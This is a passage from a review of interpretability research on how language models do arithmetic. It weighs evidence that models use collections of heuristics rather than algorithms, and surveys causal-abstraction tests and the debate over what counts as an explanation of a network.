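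The rule fails more often when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. This happens in about 30% of random sums. Gemma's and Mistral's accuracy on the first digit falls roughly as the rule predicts.

Even a heuristic such as a one-column lookahead fails at an identifiable step, so mistakes at carries do not show that a model is running the school algorithm badly.

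### Sums of up to a hundred digits

Larger models also make mistakes at carries when the numbers are long enough. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Rewording the prompt in several ways did not significantly improve accuracy.

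Two kinds of error account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, an answer starting 567900 fits 5555550 + 123456. Bie and colleagues required the first six digits to match, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time.
- In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high where the next column adds up to 9, or one too low where it adds up to 10. Answering 302 to 147 + 255 is an example, because the middle column adds up to 10 once it includes the carry from the units.

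Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Misalignment seems to depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Long numbers can be difficult because of their layout as well as their carries. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these effects. Small networks learn two-digit sums and are then given the same range of values in a three-digit layout (049 + 007), followed by true three-digit sums without and with a carry into the hundreds.

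Close carry errors behave largely like independent accidents. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability $p$, it should solve a sum with $n$ such columns with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

About 19% of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. If the chance $p$ of an error on each borderline column were 1%, the model would get about 83% of 100-digit sums right.

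Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors next to columns that add up to 9 or 10 were much more common than other carrying errors. A pupil who occasionally slips in long addition should forget to carry about as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. A rough estimate of size would produce the pattern they found, because 9 and 10 lie on either side of the point where a carry begins. Claude 3.5 Haiku's pathway for approximate size could fail in this way, but this connection is a guess because the data consist only of answers.

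### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Some errors appear only on sequences unlike those a model was trained on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy on the next step is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the world. Its example is a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

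They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, based on taxi records. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. The true map scores 1 on both tests.

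| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current location | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks still produced 97% valid routes when they replaced half of its turns. Even so, a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just occasional slips.

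Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined what a trained network relies on when it learns a new task from limited data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. An automatic search for a formula that fitted its predictions gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one of these laws, the force depended only on the mass of a single body. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law.

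A formula search returns some formula even when the predictions it is applied to are poor, so the strange formulas are not laws that the network contains. The important result is that the predictions were poor and inconsistent, even though the network had seen only orbits that obey one law. Vafa and colleagues link this to the bags of heuristics that other researchers had found in studies of Othello and arithmetic.

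They also trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the correct boards, so the networks seem to group positions by their legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) seems to conflict with this. It concludes that all seven language models it trained on Othello learn the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy. Both results can be right if a network stores a board and uses it to choose moves, but does not rely on it when it learns something new. These tests of behaviour show that the network does not apply one compact model of the domain wherever that model would help, but they cannot show that it contains local rules.

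### How Pythia's heuristics grew

The contrast between shortest paths and random walks shows that training data affects what a network learns, but it doesn't show how the network changes during training. Nikankin and colleagues could follow that process for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B because its developers published its checkpoints. They examined 13 of them, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

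The researchers first checked how many of the final heuristic neurons already had the same label at each earlier checkpoint. The share rose gradually. Each checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role. To see how much these mattered, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness with all of a checkpoint's heuristic neurons, then with only those that kept their role to the end of training. On average, the neurons that kept their role accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution.

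The researchers also checked whether a different mechanism had done the arithmetic early in training and faded later. At each checkpoint, they again knocked out the neurons whose heuristics matched each prompt, using 50 prompts per operator that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy collapsed every time, as it does in the final model. Pythia therefore seems to have depended on these neurons throughout training, unlike the modular-addition networks that memorised sums before they learned a general method.

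The evidence has two large gaps. It starts about 16% of the way through training, when the model could already do some arithmetic, so an earlier mechanism may have formed and disappeared before then. The final model still fails on most additions and nearly all subtractions, so it may never have reached the stage at which a better method would replace its current one.

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may settle on simple strategies early and then reinforce them, and that improving their arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture.

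### When ordinary training misses a method

Multiplication offers direct evidence that a change in training can make the difference. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers with two layers on products of two four-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer with the units digit first. Number the digits of the factors $a_0,a_1,\dots$ and $b_0,b_1,\dots$ from the right. Digit $c_k$ of the answer then follows from a running sum:

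$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10$$

For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. The middle digits are the hard ones. In a product of two four-digit numbers, $c_3$ depends on 10 of the 16 products of single digits, and $c_4$ depends on 13.

With ordinary training on 80,800 examples, the network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It quickly learned the last two digits and the leading one, then the hundreds digit, but never the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading one. The leading digit is presumably easy because the rough size of the factors, together with the digits already written, almost determines it. A network with 12 layers did no better, although Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters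 that reached 95%.

They then trained the same two-layer network on examples that spelled out the partial products and running sums between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of this working, until none remained. This network got every product right in a held-out test. Its first attention layer collects pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieves the information needed for each answer digit. The network also represents digits using patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which Bai and colleagues did not find in the network that failed. A third network never saw any written working but was trained to predict $\hat c_k$ as an extra task, and it reached 99% accuracy.

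The architecture could therefore implement a working method that ordinary training did not find. Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to its weights reduces the error. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the failure to writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. Under either explanation, a network's failure to learn a method is weak evidence that networks of its kind cannot carry it out.

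### Mental arithmetic, written steps and code

The heuristics in Llama3-8B work within a single pass through the network, where the model must have the whole answer to a short sum ready by the last layer. A 100-digit answer takes at least 34 passes at three digits per token. But a model that writes the leading digits first still has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached.

Writing out the steps removes this difficulty. If a model adds column by column from the right and writes down each carry, every step involves two digits and a carry, so there are only 200 possible cases. A network that handles those cases by lookup or by a bag of heuristics can then follow the school algorithm, because the order of the steps is in the text. It must be very reliable, though. With 99.9% accuracy per column, it would get about 90% of 100-column sums completely right, and with 99.99%, about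 99%.

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run programs. It usually wrote a short Python script, so the network did not need to do the addition itself. It was the only system in their test whose accuracy did not drop substantially with length. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

The other scores in that test come from models from 2025 or earlier that were told to give only the answer. A reasoning model may still work in hidden text first, so even these scores may not measure arithmetic done without intermediate text. They are also not evidence about models released in 2026, with or without written steps.

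A network can also repeat steps by design. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a transformer with 280 adjustable parameters that applies the same layer repeatedly, each time evaluating the innermost brackets of a logical expression. After training only on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, it evaluated longer and deeper ones without error. The same design reached 100% accuracy on modular arithmetic. It is far from a general language model, because it needs fully bracketed input and a special encoding of bracket depth.

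Small open models' use of rules for mental arithmetic therefore does not limit what larger systems can do. A larger model may have learned a better method for a single pass, and even if it hasn't, it can write out its steps or run a program.

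## Telling an algorithm from a collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues would label a Llama3-8B neuron that fires for sums between 900 and 999 as a range rule, while Baeumel and colleagues assign it to the hundreds circuit of a digit-by-digit method. Similarly, one paper describes GPT-J as using a bag of heuristics, and another describes it as using the Clock algorithm.

Papers that describe a network as running an "algorithm" and papers that describe it as using a "bag of heuristics" disagree about the network only if their descriptions predict different results for some input or some change to the network. Researchers can then run that experiment to see which prediction holds. Otherwise the dispute is about wording, as it would be between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so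 no measurement can favour one over the other.

### Swapping a procedure's variables

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a high-level procedure describes what a network does. Researchers write the procedure as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and propose which part of the network's activations holds each variable. Then they run the network on one input and replace that part with its value from another input. The procedure describes the network if each replacement changes the network's output in the same way that replacing the corresponding variable would change the procedure's result.

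Feucht and colleagues found a procedure of this kind for month questions, which first adds and then converts the sum to a month. A researcher can copy one variable at a time from "six months after October" into the question "what month is two months after April?"

| Variable copied | Calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 4 = 6 | June |
| Starting month | 2 + 10 = 12 | December |
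| Number of months | 6 + 4 = 10 | October |
| Sum | 6 + 10 = 16 | April |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. If a network answered December and October after the first two swaps but still answered June after the third, its IIA would be 67%. In practice, researchers use many pairs of inputs and calculate IIA separately for each variable.

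Swaps can test which of two procedures a model uses, even when both give the same answers. A model that moved around a circle of 12 months would also answer every month question correctly, but it would have no variable that distinguishes a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, since both mean March. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from month questions into plain additions, Llama wrote different numbers for sums of 3 and 15.

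A bag of heuristics can also be written as a causal model, with one variable per rule and an output that adds up the rules' support for each answer. Causal abstraction is therefore not inherently biased toward algorithms. But interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) suits a bag poorly because it scores only the final answer. Suppose we copy "the result lies between 150 and 180" into a subtraction whose result is 40. The other rules still support 40, so the bag predicts a shift in the logits but perhaps no change in the answer. A fair test would compare the predicted and actual shifts, which the knockouts by Nikankin and colleagues did not do.

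### Steps that a network represents but does not pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested a case in which the candidate algorithm was fully explicit. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from 0 on the right, is

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N=500$, $B=7$ and $D=2$, the first step gives $7^2=49$. Dividing 500 by 49 gives about 10.2, which rounds down to 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the answer.

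Darade and Thorat trained three copies of a ten-layer transformer on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The copies averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base withheld from training. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered the intermediate value $B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2=1.00$) and the quotient $N/B^D$ nearly as well (0.96). The final answer was easiest to recover in the last layer, at an output position. The steps thus appeared in roughly the order the formula requires.

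In one control, a linear formula applied directly to $N$, $B$ and $D$ predicted the quotient much less well than these probes did ($R^2=0.50$), so the probes were not just picking up simple correlations with the inputs. In another, however, probes recovered the intermediate quantities from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training, so a successful probe does not show that a network uses the quantity to produce its answer.

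The causal test examined what the output positions read, through attention, from the token for $D$. If the network calculated the quotient at that token and passed it on, this information should depend on $N$ and $B$ as well as $D$. Darade and Thorat therefore ran the network on one prompt but replaced this information with what the output positions would have read from the $D$ token on a second prompt, the donor, which differed in only one of the three inputs. The examples in the table are illustrations, but the percentages are measured averages.

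| Donor differs in | Example of a donor | Donor's answer | Output keeps original answer | Output switches to donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | $N=450$, $B=7$, $D=2$ | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | $N=500$, $B=6$, $D=2$ | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | $N=500$, $B=7$, $D=1$ | 1 | 0% | 99.84% |

If this route carried the quotient, switches would have appeared in all three rows. Evidently, the only information the output positions receive from the $D$ token is which digit the prompt asks for. Consistent with this, a search for the most important attention routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions along mostly separate routes and combine there. Keeping only those routes, about a fifth of the candidates, preserved 93.4% accuracy.

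Millière and Buckner illustrate the general problem with an analogy in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer could in principle work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Millière and Buckner hold that an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. The activation at the $D$ token carries information about the quotient, but Darade and Thorat found no influence on behaviour along the route they tested.

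Darade and Thorat ruled out one causal model, in which the network calculates the steps at the $D$ token and passes them on. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and the network could still calculate the whole formula there. Their experiment therefore does not show that the network uses heuristics. The same caution applies to Llama, where probes can read the right answer from the middle layers onwards.

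### Several circuits and algorithms for one behaviour

Passing a causal test is weaker evidence for a procedure if rival procedures also pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can calculate this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

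In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. This gave 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

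XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has to pass few checks. A procedure for adding two numbers below 100 has to predict the results of swaps among 10,000 sums, so presumably far fewer candidates would survive. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained to compute several logic gates at once also had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid explanations to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

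The result also depends on how freely researchers may match activations to variables. Feucht and colleagues limited their search to at most 8 linear directions for months and 16 for plain addition, out of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any such limit, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. If each input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm needs, so the map does the computation.

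Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and their flexible maps reached 100% IIA. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the simplicity of a successful map is itself evidence. The results for Llama's months are fairly strong by this standard because they rely on few directions. Llama's number circles fit the restriction to straight directions, since each circle lies in a plane and researchers can swap the whole plane.

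In language models, too, several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves under mild assumptions. This is because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output.

Different circuits can implement the same method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token that had appeared earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but each worked about as well on tokens of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their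 tests could detect different methods, they trained small networks to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests did detect the difference.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for variants of the same task that differed in features such as complexity. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit's failure on a closely related prompt is therefore better evidence of a separate mechanism than a difference in shape between circuits.

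These results undermine any claim to have found *the* circuit or *the* algorithm in a network. This applies to the bag of heuristics too, because the 3,200 neurons per operator that Nikankin and colleagues selected may be one of many adequate sets. The results weaken negative findings much less, since a procedure that mispredicts a swap is wrong about that part of the network however many other procedures remain. A successful prediction, such as that silencing a particular neuron will change a particular answer, also still stands, but researchers can infer less from it about the rest of the computation.

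### Comparing the lengths of descriptions

When several descriptions fit, the obvious choice is the shortest. For adding whole numbers with sums up to 1,000, the candidates differ enormously in length.

| Description | Size | Sums it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 501,501 entries | Results up to 1,000 | Everything outside the table |
| Labelled neurons | 3,200, of which about 2,900 have labels | Numbers up to 300 | How strongly each neuron fires and what it writes |
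| Periodic neurons | 28, each with a period and a phase | Numbers from 1 to 100 | The rest of the network |
| School method | A few lines | All whole numbers | The model's mistakes |

By this count, the neurons provide a description about 28 times shorter than a table for numbers up to 300, the range Nikankin and colleagues used. That table needs 90,601 entries. Comparing the neurons with the larger table gives a ratio of more than 150, but this overstates the difference because the ranges don't match.

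The neurons' labels also leave out most of what the neurons do. Each Llama neuron has three weight vectors of 4,096 entries, so writing out 3,200 neurons exactly takes about 39 million numbers, far more than the table contains. The list of neurons is short only because the labels omit this detail, and nobody could calculate 226 + 68 from the labels alone.

The 28 neurons sit in one layer and cover smaller sums, so they are not a shorter replacement for the 3,200. A complete description of addition on circles would also have to include how the other MLP layers and the attention heads supply the circular positions of the two numbers and turn the resulting angles into a token.

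The school method is the shortest description of addition, but it isn't necessarily the best description of how Llama adds. It predicts no errors, while Llama3-8B gets about 3% of additions wrong. If that rate held for all 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, the school method would need a list of about 2,700 exceptions to match the model's answers, and it still wouldn't correctly describe anything about the model's neurons. A fair comparison has to count such corrections as part of a description's length and hold every description to the same level of detail.

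An explanation's length is also a poor guide when the alternatives are about equally long. Méloux and colleagues question whether to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Comparing lengths can rule out a complete lookup table in Llama, but it is not precise enough to choose between a few hundred periodic neurons and a few hundred well-defined rules.

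### Reuse across tasks

If a model has one procedure for addition, it should use that procedure wherever a problem calls for adding. If it relies on shallow associations with particular prompts, it should use different neurons for different prompts. The evidence from Llama fits a single procedure rather well. Feucht and colleagues chose the most relevant neurons in layer 18 separately for each task and found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one were among the 28 for plain addition. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that, in each of the three Llama models it covers, a probe could first read the answer reliably at the same layer for symbols, code and word problems.

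This rules out a separate set of heuristics for each kind of prompt. It is much weaker evidence against a bag of heuristics about numbers, since rules such as "the result ends in 5" are equally useful for months, money and code, and a model could reuse the same rules for all of them.

A model can also reuse only part of a computation. Llama-3.1-8B can turn 14 into February, but Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. The conversion step therefore seems specific to each kind of question, even though the addition before it is shared.

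### Behaviour on unseen ranges

A correct general algorithm keeps working on numbers outside the range of the training examples, while a rule such as "between 150 and 180" does not apply outside its interval. Testing Llama on numbers outside its training range is hard because nobody knows which short sums were in its training text. Researchers can run this test on networks they train themselves, but withholding random examples is not enough. Darade and Thorat's withheld problems used numbers and bases from the same range as the training problems, and they say the high score on those problems does not prove unlimited generalisation.

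Failure outside the range also doesn't imply that a model uses a bag of heuristics. A model that adds on circles can confuse 22 with 122, so it could fail on larger sums while following a compact procedure. The type of error is more informative. A model that adds on circles should get the last two digits right and the hundreds wrong, as when Llama sometimes gave 114 instead of 14. A model that had learned last-digit rules but no range rules for the new numbers should get only the last digit right.

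### Removing one type of rule

If a model uses separate rules, removing one type should harm only the sums it applies to. When Nikankin and colleagues knocked out rules by type, matching sums were damaged more for most rules, but this comparison needs a control for how widely a model shares its parts across tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing a task's circuit of whole components, mostly MLP layers, damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only a small part of each example's circuit. A bag of heuristics would produce this low overlap because different sums use different rules, but so might redundancy in the model or noise in how researchers select the neurons.

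If a model adds on circles, removing a neuron should cause a different kind of damage. For example, the contribution of the neuron of period 10 to the correct answer follows a squared cosine, so the labelling procedure would call it a rule for sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The table shows how much the correct answer should lose under each account when researchers remove this neuron, as a share of the largest loss.

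| Last digit of the sum | Strict rule | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 6 or 8 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0, 4, 5 or 9 | 0 | 0.10 |

The accounts differ most on sums ending in 1, 3, 6 or 8. Nikankin and colleagues compared sums that fit a rule with sums that do not, so these near misses were grouped with sums ending in 0 or 5. Sorting the same knockout results by last digit would show whether the damage stops at the edge of the rule or fades gradually. If it fades, a defender of the bag-of-heuristics account could redefine the rule to apply by degrees, with weights following the squared cosine. The two descriptions would then predict the same damage from removing this neuron and differ only in wording.

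## Whether a collection of heuristics explains a model

Researchers could accept every measurement that Nikankin and colleagues made in Llama3-8B and still disagree about whether anyone has explained how the model subtracts. One position is that the list of rules is the explanation. Another is that a list of 3,200 neurons only records what is there. A third is that some parts of a model have an explanation and others have only a list. People who hold these positions rarely dispute experimental results, but they disagree about what an explanation should let someone do.

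### The list as the explanation

A mechanic who explains an engine names its parts, describes what each one does and predicts what happens if one fails. Nikankin and colleagues did much the same for arithmetic. They labelled neurons and used the labels to identify the ones that particular sums depend on. They concluded that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", so they regard the bag of heuristics as a third kind of mechanism, not as a sign that they failed to find an algorithm. They also argue that the Fourier features Zhou and colleagues found are only part of a more complex mechanism, which suggests that they don't expect a simpler account to replace the list of heuristics.

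The mechanic's standard does not require a short explanation. Biologists explain digestion with a long list of enzymes, many of which break down some of the same substances. Few people would call that explanation a failure just because no single reaction accounts for all of digestion.

A 2024 forum post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, extends this view to all neural networks. Its author defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. One example is a rule that adds 5 to a "dog" signal when the signals for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. Heuristics in one layer feed heuristics in the next, so even planning could consist of them. The author claims that this is a useful model of how neural networks compute and, with less confidence, that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach human-level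 AI. The author wants researchers to study heuristics instead of features, because a heuristic describes something the network does.

The author doesn't ask for one true list. Several lists could explain the same computation, provided that each one is faithful, complete, free of unnecessary parts and comprehensible. This makes the view compatible with the discovery that many different circuits can account for one behaviour. The author distinguishes three degrees of success, and the evidence on addition goes some way towards the first two:

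- A weak victory would break a single run of the model into heuristics, perhaps a thousand to a million of them. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 comes fairly close, although it takes attention as given and its error nodes hide part of the computation.
- A medium victory would cover every heuristic a model uses for a task, across all variations of the task. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operators with numbers up to 300, but 9% of the neurons had no label, and later work found that many labels change when the same sum appears in words or code.
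- A strong victory would list every heuristic in the model and how they all combine. Nobody has come near this for a general-purpose model.

### Simple gates and incomprehensible computers

One reader of the post objected that simple parts can make an incomprehensible whole. A logic gate, which takes one or two bits and returns one, is easy to understand, but people could not tell what program a computer is running from a diagram of all its gates. Likewise, people may not be able to understand a network even if it consists entirely of simple rules. The objection matters because the author had conceded that anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough, and had offered human understanding as the more testable part of the hypothesis.

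The author replied that automated tools could describe much of the network, and that people would probably not need to understand many heuristics at once. The list should at least be easier to understand than the original network.

The work on addition supports the author's second point better than the first. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose labels fitted a sum brought accuracy close to zero, so any one sum depends heavily on a small part of the list of heuristics. But the automatic descriptions of Llama's last-digit neurons mostly mention dates and lists, so a reader would not infer from them that the neurons are used for addition.

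The reader also proposed limits that would make the intuition testable. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five heuristics below it, influence fewer than five above it, and pass on at most 30 bits. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for sums ending in 5 would fail the first limit if it has a separate input for each of the five pairs of last digits that produce such a sum (0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8). The exact number matters less than having a limit researchers could check. The author preferred to gather more evidence before adding such limits.

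Without limits on what qualifies as a heuristic, the hypothesis can fit evidence that seems to count against it. Other readers pointed out that GPT-4 decodes ciphers better when each letter has moved only a few places along the alphabet, as expected of a model that works step by step. The author answered that heuristics that each move a letter by one place, with a limited ability to combine, would give the same result. That is true, but "move one place and repeat" is also a short procedure that works for every shift, so on this use of the word "heuristic", a model can run an algorithm and still be a bag of heuristics.

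The author also points out a weakness in most of the evidence in this field. Simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will find more heuristics even in a network that contains plenty of both.

### The case that the list is only a catalogue

The labels for Llama's neurons are too imprecise to calculate with, and they do not cover numbers above 300 because the labelling procedure never tested any. People who think a catalogue is the best researchers can hope for do not expect better labels to solve this problem.

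In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large models resemble the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were possible, they suggest, a far smaller and simpler model would have been enough. They add that a compressed account loses the unusual cases, where many risks arise.

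For addition, this conclusion is true and poses no problem. Nobody needs a language model to add, because a pocket calculator does it better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most of its errors on long sums by writing a short program. The argument therefore doesn't show that a model's addition has no short explanation. It is stronger for facts, because no short program generates the sports that 1,500 athletes play.

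The comparison between terabytes and a kilobyte also concerns a whole model, but most researchers try to explain one ability at a time, so what matters is how much of the network that ability uses. Addition in Llama3-8B used about 1.5% of the neurons in the later layers, which is a small share but still far too many neurons to describe in a paragraph.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind also gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into interpretable features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. More recent results on addition carry over better between formats.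 The neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied in Llama carried over well between symbols, words and code, although their labels did not.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the general claim that explanations must become useless as models grow. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. But "built" overstates how much of a network people design. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, more accurately compares training a model to growing a tomato plant from seed. The gardener waters and weeds but does not design the plant. Potts's argument about access is stronger, because researchers can record and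 change every activation in a network, which no biologist can do with a brain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits, which fits the research on number circles rather well. A circle is a pattern that many neurons read and write, and steering it changes the answer. So for part of Llama's arithmetic, studying a pattern across neurons gave a shorter account that still describes a mechanism.

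### Predicting a model without running it

Some sceptics go further and argue that the fastest way to predict a complex system is to let it run, a property called computational irreducibility. The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea to advanced AI agents, arguing that the most efficient way to predict what an agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. Its author accepts that simplified models could make robust predictions about unfamiliar situations, but only limited ones.

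Llama's arithmetic is not irreducible in this sense. Anyone with a calculator can predict its answers to about 97% of additions with numbers up to 300, without running the model or knowing anything about its neurons. But this doesn't explain the mechanism, and it fails on the other 3% of sums, where knowing the mechanism would be most useful.

Some of these failures are also predictable. The one-column lookahead rule, for example, is a single heuristic that correctly predicts which sums Gemma and Mistral tend to get wrong, and it makes predictions for sums nobody has tried. The labels for Llama's neurons have not yet led to a prediction of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues found only slightly stronger support for the correct answer in sums the model got right than in those it got wrong. A heuristic can therefore be used to predict behaviour as well as describe it, but its label has to describe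 the computation in enough detail to predict where it will fail.

For facts, the equivalent of the calculator is a reference book. It can predict the model's answers about famous people, but not which obscure facts the model has failed to store. No rule about the facts themselves could predict this either, though how often a topic appears in the training data gives a rough estimate.

### Reliable and unreliable parts together

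The third position is that a model contains both general mechanisms and crude shortcuts, and that both affect the same answer. In a 2024 essay, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, describes language models as collections of competing mechanisms. One might retrieve knowledge, another copy from the prompt and a third predict from the last few words, and all of them contribute to predicting the next word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly places low-level heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms in one hierarchy.

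Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about AI for general readers, approaches the issue through world models, which are internal models of how some part of the world works. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she summarises a scale proposed by Andreas that orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table has answers only to the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, a mechanical orrery shows where the planets will be next month, and a simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

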